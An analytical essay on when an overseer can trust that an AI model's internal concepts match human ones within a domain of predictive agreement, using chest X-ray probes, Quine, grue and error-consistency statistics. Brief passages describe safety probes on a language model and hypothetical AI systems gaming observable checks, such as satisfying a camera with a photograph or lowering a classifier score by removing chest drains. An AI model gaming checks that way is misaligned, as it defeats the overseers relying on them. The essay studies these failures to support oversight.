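# Predictive agreement as a basis for trusting an AI's concepts within a limited domain

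## The overseer's question and the argument from agreement

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Some AI safety researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. An overseer, such as a hospital board, a regulator, or a safety team at the company that built the model, then has to decide whether to rely on the results. The overseer wants to know whether the model's internal concepts match human ones, for example whether "collapsed lung" in a monitoring tool's report means what a doctor would mean by it.

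We probably can't expect a model's concepts to match human concepts across everything the model can represent. A more modest proposal is to claim a match only for the part of the world where human and model make the same predictions. This part is the domain D, which consists of a set of situations and the questions people ask about them.

### A model that reads chest X-rays

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually confirm it with an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examines how MedCLIP, a medical AI model, handles the condition. This example can introduce all five terms that the proposal needs.

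A *prediction* is a probability that a person or model assigns to an outcome before checking it. A radiologist looking at a new chest X-ray might give an 80% probability that a CT scan will find air outside the lung, and a model might output 0.8 for the same outcome. The CT result is an *observable*, something both human and model can predict and then check. Other observables are the breath sounds on the suspected side of the chest and whether air comes out through a needle. The main dataset used by Pedersen and colleagues is NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays whose disease labels come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports. The observable in this dataset is therefore what the report says, and a model trained on the labels learns to predict the report's contents rather than the disease itself.

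The collapse is a *latent variable*, or latent, which is an unobserved quantity that a predictor uses to explain observables. The radiologist infers the leak without seeing it directly on the film, and that one leak explains the shadow on the film, the faint breath sounds and the breathlessness. A latent formally represents a concept.

Each layer of the network turns the film into a vector of numbers, called the film's *representation* (or embedding) at that layer. No entry in the vector is labeled "collapsed lung". If the network has a counterpart to the doctor's latent, it is somewhere in those numbers, possibly spread over hundreds of them.

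A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's representations. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. Each probe averages the network's output at that point across the image, takes a weighted sum of the averages, and converts the sum into a probability of pneumothorax. The researchers trained the probes to fit the labels on about 70,000 films and left the network itself unchanged. On 25,596 new films, the final probe reached an AUROC of 0.839, which means it scored a random film labelled with pneumothorax above a random film without that label about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

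The score describes the probe's predictions. It leaves open what the probe is picking up.

### Same predictions, different insides

The general form of this difficulty is older than neural networks. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, the philosopher Quine (1975) asked whether two theories could have exactly the same observable consequences and still differ about what lies behind them. One of Quine's examples is a physics text with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped throughout. The new text contradicts the old one, but no experiment can tell them apart as long as neither word appears in reports of observations. Quine did not count the new text as a real rival, because a two-line dictionary translates one text into the other.

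The worrying case is a rival theory with the same observable consequences as ours and no dictionary, however complicated, for translating between them. Quine left open whether our system of the world must have such a rival. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that one exists for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a computer could in principle list. These are theories in formal logic, so the proof doesn't apply directly to networks that output probabilities. But the distinction between rivals with and without a dictionary does carry over. A latent is *translatable* if there is a dictionary for it, meaning that its value can be computed from the other party's latents.

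Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put the problem in terms of probabilities. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models $M^A$ and $M^B$ of the same observables $X$, and they agree on every outcome $x$:

$$P[X = x \mid M^A] = P[X = x \mid M^B]$$

Their latents can still be completely different. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy example in which Alice models a run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet. Alice's model contains a latent, the bias of the die, but the equation above does not by itself guarantee that anything in Bob's network corresponds to it.

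Networks that differ in the harmless way are easy to build. A network with two layers and no nonlinear steps turns an input $x$ into a hidden representation $h = W_1 x$ and then into an output $W_2 h$. If we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, the hidden representation becomes $Qh$, but the output is $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x = W_2W_1x$, the same as before for every input. This is roughly an arithmetic version of Quine's word swap. A probe fitted to the old representation will generally give wrong results on the new one, but anyone who knows $Q$ can correct the probe.

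Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way in which two-layer linear networks can solve the same task with different hidden representations, and the freedom goes well beyond $Q$. They also took an ordinary nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and altered its weights until the grid of its hidden activations on 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. (There is a limit to this. Braun and colleagues found that networks have much less freedom if they must keep working when noise disturbs their weights.)

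Someone had to put the elephants there on purpose, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the difference came from ordinary training. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. It takes a pixel's position and outputs a colour, and over all pixels it draws a skull. The researchers then trained a second network of the same architecture, from random weights, to reproduce that skull. The two pictures are effectively identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing one particular weight opens or closes the mouth. In the second network, the symmetry is absent until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

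This example is hard because producing the picture is all the network does. Two predictors can agree on every question, and one of them may still have no single part that corresponds to "mouth". Kumar and colleagues also examined the second network along other axes, in case their choice of axes was hiding a tidy structure. The disorder remained, though this doesn't prove that no dictionary exists.

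### Why the overseer needs the concepts as well

Even when a model predicts well, its internal concepts matter, because people phrase instructions and safety checks in human concepts, while the model plans in its own.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another part searches for the sequence whose predicted video looks best to humans. The owner cares about where the diamond is, and thinks of its location in terms like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one variable for each point in space, recording whatever is at that point. In principle, someone could then translate simply by searching the points for the diamond and checking which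 of the owner's options its location falls under. But they would first have to find those variables and know that they are the right ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

The owner can't avoid this problem by writing the instruction in terms of observables. Holding a photograph of a diamond up to the lens would satisfy "Make sure the camera shows a diamond." *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the general reason, which it calls the pointers problem. The things people care about, such as their friends, are latents in their own picture of the world.

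Safety checks that read a model's internals are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use activations from a middle layer of Google's language model to score whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. People defined the category "cyber misuse", and the check is only as good as the match between that category and whatever the probe detects.

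The X-ray case has a well-known example of a poor fit. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined an earlier classifier on the NIH films. Its overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly hid the weaker performance on the rest.

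A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and the classifier seems to have relied on something like "collapsed lung, or a patient whose collapsed lung has already been treated". A hospital that used such a model to prioritize collapsed lungs would tend to put treated patients ahead of untreated ones, who are in more danger. Researchers call this kind of stand-in a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists others, including pen marks next to skin lesions. The gap was much smaller for MedCLIP, which scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, Pedersen and colleagues warn that the drain labels were unreliable. Of the five films they examined closely, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

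### The argument in four premises

Written out, the proposal to trust a model's concepts within a domain goes like this:

1. On domain D, the human and the model make the same predictions.
2. Where they make the same predictions, the model holds something translatable into the human concept.
3. The overseer can find that something and read it.
4. The case at hand lies in D, and the overseer can tell that it does.

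So the overseer may trust the reading in this case.

For the X-ray model, D might be frontal films of adults without a chest drain, together with questions such as what a CT scan will show. Premise 1 then requires the doctor and the model to assign the same probabilities to those observables, within a stated tolerance. This is stricter than requiring the same success rate, because two readers can make equally many mistakes but on different patients. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found that 16 of 20 pairs of networks with different training histories came to match in accuracy, but the matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

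Premise 2 moves from the model's outputs to its internals, and this is the step that Quine's problem challenges. The premise requires translation in only one direction. The doctor's "collapsed lung" must be computable from the model's latents, but the model may hold any amount of other information. Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of this premise for "natural latents", their term for latents that meet certain conditions.

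An overseer also needs the other two premises before a result of that kind is useful on a ward. Premise 3 fails if the network contains a translatable latent but the overseer's probe detects the drain instead. Premise 4 requires the overseer to know that a new patient's film belongs to D. The film might fall outside D because it shows a child, or because it has a small drain half hidden in a top corner, as some of the mislabelled NIH films did. It isn't enough for the film to belong to D by luck, because the overseer has to know when to stop relying on the probe's reading.

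The argument needs all four premises. An overseer who is 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true.

### What the restriction buys and what it costs

The main benefit of restricting the claim to D is that the overseer does not have to show that the human and the model see the world alike. The two can have learned from different data and disagree about almost everything outside D. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AIs can learn from variables that tell humans little. The reply was that the framework applies whenever two agents agree about some parts of the world, whatever they predict about the rest. The restriction also makes the claim easier to test. The overseer can use a stack of films with CT results to show that doctor and model disagree on D, but it is hard to say what would refute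 "the model thinks like a doctor".

The drawback is that the argument supports no conclusions where the model can predict things that people cannot. For example, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), which reviews earlier work by Gichoya and others, reports that models can infer patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy even when clinicians cannot. The models can do this from the distribution of grey levels alone, with all anatomical information removed. The experiments in *RadDiff* (2026) suggest that the cues are largely non-biological confounders. Since humans and models do not make the same predictions about recorded race, that question lies outside D, and the argument supports no claim about whatever latent the models use to answer it. The same film can still be inside D for the question about the CT scan, so a domain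 has to specify questions as well as situations.

The argument does not cover some of the cases where a model would be most useful. Within D, the doctor would have made the same prediction anyway, so the gain is mostly in speed or cost. If the model detects a collapsed lung that the doctor would miss, their predictions differ, and the argument gives the overseer no grounds for trusting the probe on that film.

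## What it means for two concepts to match within a domain

Premise 2 is that the model holds something translatable into the human concept, but translatability is only one thing an overseer could mean by a "match". Two radiologists who sort the same films into the same piles match in one sense, and they match in a stronger sense if they would also predict the same outcome for each patient after treatment.

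### Four strengths of match

Take a doctor, a model and a domain D. For a situation $x$ in D, such as a particular patient, let $H(x)$ be the value of the doctor's latent and $M(x)$ the value of the model's. The two concepts can match in four ways:

1. *Same cases.* Both parties apply the label to the same situations in D. Philosophers call the set of things a term applies to its extension, so these concepts are co-extensive in D.
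2. *Translation.* There is a function $f$ such that $H(x) = f(M(x))$ for every $x$ in D.
3. *Same response to intervention.* If someone performs an action $a$ that turns $x$ into a new situation $a(x)$, the translation still works: $H(a(x)) = f(M(a(x)))$. This has to hold for every action on a stated list.
4. *Same role in reasoning.* Both parties count the same things as evidence for the concept and draw the same conclusions from it. This is close to what psychologists call a concept's intension, which *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes as the characteristic properties that determine what belongs to it.

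The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but two concepts can share the same cases without having a translation, or have a translation without sharing the same cases. Suppose one nurse measures temperature to a tenth of a degree, and another uses a strip that only shows whether it is above 38°C. They agree about who has a fever, but nobody can work out the first nurse's reading from the strip. Conversely, a model's latent might be low for collapsed lungs and high for healthy ones. Flipping the sign translates it perfectly, but a doctor who took high values to mean collapse would be wrong about every patient.

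A translation can also be approximate. Wentworth and Lorell, whose theorem gives conditions under which $f$ must exist, measure the approximation error as the uncertainty about $H$ that remains once $M$ is known, which is zero for an exact translation. If $M$ always leaves us 99% sure of a yes-or-no $H$, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

### Hearts, kidneys and triangles

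Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, noted that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to exactly the same creatures, although they differ in meaning. We can let D be healthy vertebrates, where this is true. (Snails are less clear. They have hearts, but whether they have kidneys depends on whether we count the organ that does a similar job.)

Within D, the two concepts cover the same cases, and the translation leaves the value unchanged. Someone who wanted to know which animals have hearts could use a kidney detector and never get a wrong answer. But if a surgeon removes both of a dog's kidneys, "has kidneys" becomes false while "has a heart" stays true, at least for as long as the dog survives. No amount of data on healthy animals would have shown that the concepts respond differently to intervention.

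The two concepts also play different roles in reasoning, because the heart explains the pulse and the kidneys explain the urine. In D, though, a pulse is equally good evidence for both organs, since an animal with one always has the other. This explanatory difference therefore doesn't change the probabilities anyone would assign when making predictions about a healthy animal.

Two concepts can play different roles even when no intervention can change one without the other. A polygon with three sides always has three angles, however we redraw it. A child who counts sides and a child who counts corners will agree about which shapes are triangles, but a coffee stain over one corner might mislead only the second child. An overseer can usually ignore this difference, since it doesn't affect any answer about a clearly drawn shape. It matters when the evidence is incomplete, because the two parties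 will then make different mistakes.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which agrees with "green" only up to some future time $t$. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colours for an emerald first examined after $t$.

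Suppose a human reasons with "green", a model reasons with "grue", and D contains only things examined before $t$. The two concepts cover the same cases in D, so no test inside D can tell them apart. People can separate them just by waiting until after $t$ and examining new things, whereas in the dog example somebody had to operate.

Even a question about an emerald already in the drawer can concern a case outside D. Asked what colour it would be if nobody had examined it before $t$, the human answers "green", while a model that projects "grue" answers "blue". Goodman connected such counterfactuals to the difference between laws and accidents. We can infer from "All pieces of copper conduct electricity" that a given object would conduct electricity if it were copper. "All men in this room are third sons" may be true, but we can't infer from it that another man would be a third son if he were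 here.

Goodman argued that the form of a definition can't settle whether to use "green" or "grue" in predictions, even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before $t$ and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green", so the two vocabularies are symmetrical. His solution was to prefer the word with the better record of use in past predictions, which is "green". That record reflects human habits, so by itself it gives an overseer little reason to expect the same preference in a model with a different training history.

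### Momentum and the choice of tolerance

"Green" and "grue" come apart at a sharp edge, but many concepts drift apart gradually. Newton defined the momentum of an object with mass $m$ and speed $v$ as $mv$. In Einstein's theory of relativity it is $\gamma mv$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

and $c$ is the speed of light. The two values differ by a fraction $\gamma - 1$ of the Newtonian one. At 30 km/s, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the difference is about 5 parts in a billion. It reaches 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light ($0.1c$) and 1% near $0.14c$.

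To say where the two concepts stop agreeing, we have to choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The values stay within it as long as

$$v \le c\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}} \approx c\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where the approximation holds for small $\varepsilon$. A tolerance of 1% puts the edge of the domain at about $0.14c$. One part in a million puts it at about 420 km/s, and one part in a billion at about 13 km/s, so that the Earth itself is outside. Nothing physical changes at any of these speeds. "They agree on D" is therefore incomplete without a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on what an error would cost. (This example is unusually easy because we know both formulas. An overseer who doesn't know the model's formula has to look for the edge by testing.)

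A translation can work far beyond the edge of numerical agreement. If we know an object's mass and its Newtonian momentum $p_N$, its relativistic momentum is

$$p = \frac{p_N}{\sqrt{1 - (p_N/mc)^2}}$$

at any speed below $c$. At $0.9c$ the two values differ by a factor of 2.3, and the formula still converts one into the other exactly.

However, this conversion assumes that both physicists start from the same measured speed. If they predict the effect of a push, they will disagree about the speed itself. A push that would bring a particle at rest to the speed of light according to Newton would bring it to only about $0.71c$ according to Einstein. An action can also gradually carry an object out of the domain. A rocket that starts at rest and accelerates at the same rate as a falling stone would pass $0.14c$ after about 50 days.

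### Which match the overseer needs

If the overseer only wants to read off a label, it is enough for the concepts to cover the same cases. A hospital that uses a model to decide which films a radiologist sees first needs the right films to come first, whatever the model's reason for putting them there. Quine argued more generally that in a language with names for properties, "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", but without words like "necessarily", swapping two terms that apply to the same things never makes a true sentence false. He thought this was as close to sameness of meaning as we need for most purposes. If every patient is in D, and every question can be asked in this kind of language, co-extension in D is enough.

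The argument is sound, but Quine's language also leaves out contrary-to-fact conditionals. Doctors often ask questions of this kind, such as "Would this lung have re-expanded without a drain?"

Predicting the effect of an action requires that the two concepts respond to intervention in the same way. The classifier that responds to chest drains as well as collapsed lungs may agree with the doctor on films without a drain. When the doctor then inserts a drain, the lung re-expands and the doctor judges a collapse less likely. But the treatment has also moved the patient out of D. The drain is visible on the next film, so the classifier's score could go up.

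Setting a goal is more demanding still. If someone told an automated system to bring down that classifier's score, it could do so by taking the drains out. A system with a goal searches through possible actions, and it may well find ones that change the score without helping the patient. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) similarly distinguishes weak alignment, which produces statistically satisfying answers in a number of common situations, from strong alignment, which also requires understanding what agents intend and what effects they can cause. The paper describes this understanding as necessary for recognizing when human values are at risk.

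A defender of co-extension could reply that D should include the situations that actions lead to. D is *closed* under a list of actions if performing any of them in a situation in D leads to another situation in D. If a translation works everywhere in a closed D, it also works after every action on the list, so the two concepts respond alike to those interventions without any further assumption about meaning.

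This reply works, but it makes premise 1 harder to establish. The overseer now has to check agreement on films taken after treatment, which is where the drain causes trouble, and some situations can't be tested because nobody would perform the action on a patient. The list of actions may be short enough to check for a tool that sorts films, but for a system that pursues a goal, it has to cover everything the system might do, including actions its designers never thought of.

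### Whether concepts have to match before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to give the systems human values. They compare an adult with a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two may struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice, because the child doesn't have the adult's concept of volume.

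The juice example also shows how a mismatch can go unnoticed within a domain. If all the glasses have the same shape, judging by height gives the right answer every time. Pouring the juice into a glass of a different shape is the intervention that reveals the mismatch.

Rane and colleagues think that AI systems often resemble the child. One example is an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. They also use an argument from Quine to show that using the right words isn't enough. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The speaker's behaviour fits both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as meanings of the word. Rane and colleagues conclude that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure, which requires concepts to play the same role in reasoning.

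The best evidence for part of this argument comes from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can only reach the bakery's courtyard through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she does know will conclude that she prefers fast food.

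The researchers simulated this with simple mazes. When the walker didn't understand the shortcuts, a program that inferred only the walker's preferences inferred the wrong ones with high confidence. A program that inferred the preferences together with the walker's understanding of the maze got the preferences right, and did about as well as the first program when the walker understood the shortcuts. The judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to the second program's.

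These results support the claim that we can misread people's values if we ignore their concepts. They don't show that we have to learn the concepts first, since the successful program inferred concepts and values together. The mazes also had only two goals and one misunderstood feature, so the program had very few possible concepts to choose from.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) maintains that AI systems and people need compatible representations of a situation before they can align their values. But it grants that current methods of training models on human preferences work in contexts where the representations already match, which is close to restricting the claim to a domain.

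Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, respond to the mismatch differently, by proposing new words for machine concepts. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to be shared. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment. A hospital could do the same with "$\text{collapsed lung}_M$" and state the domain in which it can stand in for the doctor's term. The new word makes it harder to assume that the two concepts match, though it isn't evidence that they do.

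People don't fully share concepts with each other, which also complicates the human side of the comparison. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two different people agreed only about 50% of the time. The researchers estimated that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of its meaning. Participants also expected more agreement than there was.

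Similarity judgements test something closer to a concept's role in reasoning than to its extension, the set of things it applies to. Two people who disagree about what a finch resembles may still call the same birds finches. So people manage to cooperate without the complete match that Rane and colleagues seem to ask for. They partly anticipate this objection, accepting that two people can picture different apples and still communicate, but they want a higher standard of proof for AI because people can assume that other people have similar bodies and experiences.

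Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, propose that collaborators need only "task sufficient" alignment, meaning that their remaining differences don't matter for the job at hand. They add that a small disagreement about a critical safety requirement can matter more than a much larger one about peripheral associations. An overseer who adopts this standard probably can't use the same error tolerance for all of D. An error of 5 percentage points in predicting whether a patient will cough may be acceptable, while the same error in predicting whether a lung is about to collapse may not be.

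## Measuring whether a human and a model make the same predictions

Premise 1 can be measured once the overseer has chosen a tolerance. Researchers who compare people with models usually report how often each is right (equal skill), how often the two give the same answer (equal answers), or how often they go wrong on the same cases (equal errors). Premise 1 requires the person and the model to assign equal probabilities. If they do, and they also turn probabilities into answers in the same way, they will match on all three measures. However, they can also match on all three when their probabilities differ.

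### Equal skill at forecasting hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts cover two quantities that anyone can check later, the storm's track and its strength. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares a model from the AI company Google DeepMind with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, up to September 6, 2026. The model's average track error was as much as 30% lower for forecasts five days ahead. On strength, the model and the center did about equally well. (AI models had already beaten the official track forecasts in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).)

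The gap in track error is enough to show that the two forecasts disagree. Suppose the official five-day forecasts miss by 200 nautical miles on average and the model's miss by 140. For any storm, the official forecast's error can't be more than the model's error plus the distance between the two forecasts. The forecasts must therefore be at least 60 nautical miles apart on average, so if the tolerance is smaller than that, five-day track falls outside D.

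We learn much less from equal skill at forecasting a storm's strength. If a storm's winds reach 100 knots, forecasts of 90 and 110 both miss by 10 knots but differ from each other by 20. Identical forecasts could produce the same average errors, so someone would have to compare the two sets of forecasts storm by storm to find out how closely they agree.

Lowry compares a model's forecasts with the official ones for the track of Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026. The model had the lower track error overall, but its successive forecasts jumped back and forth while the official ones moved steadily east. Forecasters smooth their forecasts on purpose, accepting some loss of accuracy, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. A published forecast therefore partly reflects a decision about what is useful to publish, and an overseer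 who treats it as the forecaster's own prediction may misjudge how closely the model and the forecaster agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who are usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each is 90% accurate on yes/no questions and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a statistic called error consistency:

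$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of cases on which the two judges are both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share we would expect by chance. If the judges agree on 98% of questions, kappa is (0.98 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.89. Out of 1,000 questions, each judge gets 100 wrong, and they share 90 of those mistakes, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered the rest independently. In this example, that share is 89%.

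The same 98% agreement can also be no higher than chance would produce. If both judges are 99% accurate and their errors are independent, they will agree 98.02% of the time, and kappa will be about zero. Premise 1 is about the raw rate, so an overseer who can tolerate 2% disagreement may accept both pairs. Kappa matters more for premise 2. Accurate judges with unrelated methods will agree because both are usually right, but shared mistakes need another explanation. Similar errors still don't establish that the methods are similar. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always return the same result.

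Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a chair, they count as agreeing. This problem doesn't arise on yes/no questions, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) shows how much skill and agreement can differ. The study included 920 emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan within four hours. A commercial AI system and one emergency physician read the same X-rays independently. The table gives the results for patients whose CT report confirmed the finding, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

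| Finding on CT | Patients | Both found it | Only the AI | Only the physician | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 249 | 141 | 48 | 49 | 11 |
| Collapsed lung | 65 | 28 | 31 | 5 | 1 |

Of the 249 opacities, the AI found 189 and the physician found 190, so their skill on these patients was almost identical. But they gave different answers for 97 of the opacities. Kappa was about −0.07, meaning they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

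For collapsed lungs, the two readers agreed on 93–94% of all 920 patients, mainly because most patients didn't have one and both readers usually said so. Among the 65 who did, they agreed on only 29. An overseer who saw only the overall rate would miss most of the disagreement that matters. (The physician had no clinical information besides the film, and another physician might have agreed with the AI more often.)

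### People and networks on the same questions

In the original experiments, Geirhos and colleagues had people and image-recognition networks sort the same pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. Two networks with quite different designs had a kappa of 0.71.

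Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the statistic. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out, in discussing these results, that kappa can't be high when one party is much more accurate than the other. On silhouettes, for instance, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. With those accuracies, kappa can't exceed about 0.56 even if people are right on every picture the network gets right. The measurements are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials, a 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge and an accuracy near 75%, because judges who rarely make mistakes give too few errors to compare. In their reanalysis, they could not reliably rank most vision models against each other, but they confirmed that people agree with each other more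 than models agree with people.

Later vision models show the same pattern less strongly. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer models and people on a different set of images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on detecting synthetic images, and measured how strongly each pair's correct answers were correlated across images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

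*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison for language models. It covers 3,957 questions from tasks that an overseer might face, such as spotting deception or an unsafe action by an AI agent. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The committees alone were right on 12.7%, and the model alone on 15.5%. Kappa is therefore about 0.39, which is well above chance but far from full agreement. The researchers chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so the questions are hard, and agreement on routine ones is probably higher.

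Agreement can be closer on everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared a small Google model's answers with those of individual human participants. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, the model's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as participants' answers correlated with each other.

People have to make their predictions before they see the model's. Shi and colleagues also let people see three candidate answers from the model before choosing. On questions the model got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. The researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause, but people seem to have adopted the model's mistakes. If a hospital measures agreement using reports that doctors wrote with the model's output on screen, some of the agreement will be deference to the model.

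### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an overseer draws 3,000 random cases from D and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A hospital that reads 100,000 films a year could still have about 100 disagreements a year at that rate. In general, if the overseer finds no disagreement in $n$ cases, the bound is about $3/n$, so bringing it down to one in a million would take about three million cases.

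The bound is weaker for any smaller group within the sample. About 7% of Damar and Yaman's patients had a collapsed lung, so we would expect about 212 cases among 3,000 similar patients. Agreement on all of them would only bound the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs at about 1.4%. An overseer who cares mainly about collapsed lungs should sample those cases separately.

The calculation also holds only if future cases come from the same source and are drawn in the same way. Results from three thousand films of adults at one hospital put no bound on disagreement about films of children, films from another hospital's machine, or cases that a goal-seeking system has picked for their high scores.

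### Whose predictions, and in what form

"The human" in premise 1 is a simplification, because experts disagree with each other. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, twelve radiologists looked for mistakes in written reports, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. One of the AI models tested, DeepSeek-R1, had kappas of 0.42 to 0.57 with the radiologists when it was given no worked examples. It would be unreasonable to reject that model for scoring below 1 when some pairs of radiologists agreed even less.

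One response is to test whether the model agrees with a random expert as well as another expert would. This is a fair test of whether the model could join the panel, but premise 1 requires more. If two radiologists disagree about a film, the model can match at most one of their predictions, so the film is in D for at most one of them.

When experts disagree, a model can match their average prediction without agreeing with any of them. If one doctor gives a collapsed lung a 10% probability and another gives it 90%, a model that outputs 50% matches their average but agrees with neither. Premise 2 then has no obvious human concept to translate into, since nobody on the panel holds the view that the model matched. Majority votes, which Shi and colleagues used, have a similar weakness. It is probably better to name the person or team who will act on the model's output and measure agreement with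 them, leaving out cases on which the team is split.

Getting probabilities from those people is harder than getting answers. Damar and Yaman's physician marked each finding as present or absent, and the AI system didn't report scores of 50 or below. Shi and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-point scale. Even a doctor willing to give probabilities can't give all those required by the strict form of premise 1. Wentworth and Lorell's condition covers every combination of outcomes, and eight yes/no findings can combine in 256 ways. In practice, a doctor might give one probability for each of the eight findings, but these wouldn't show how the findings are related, such as whether fluid around the lung makes a collapse more likely.

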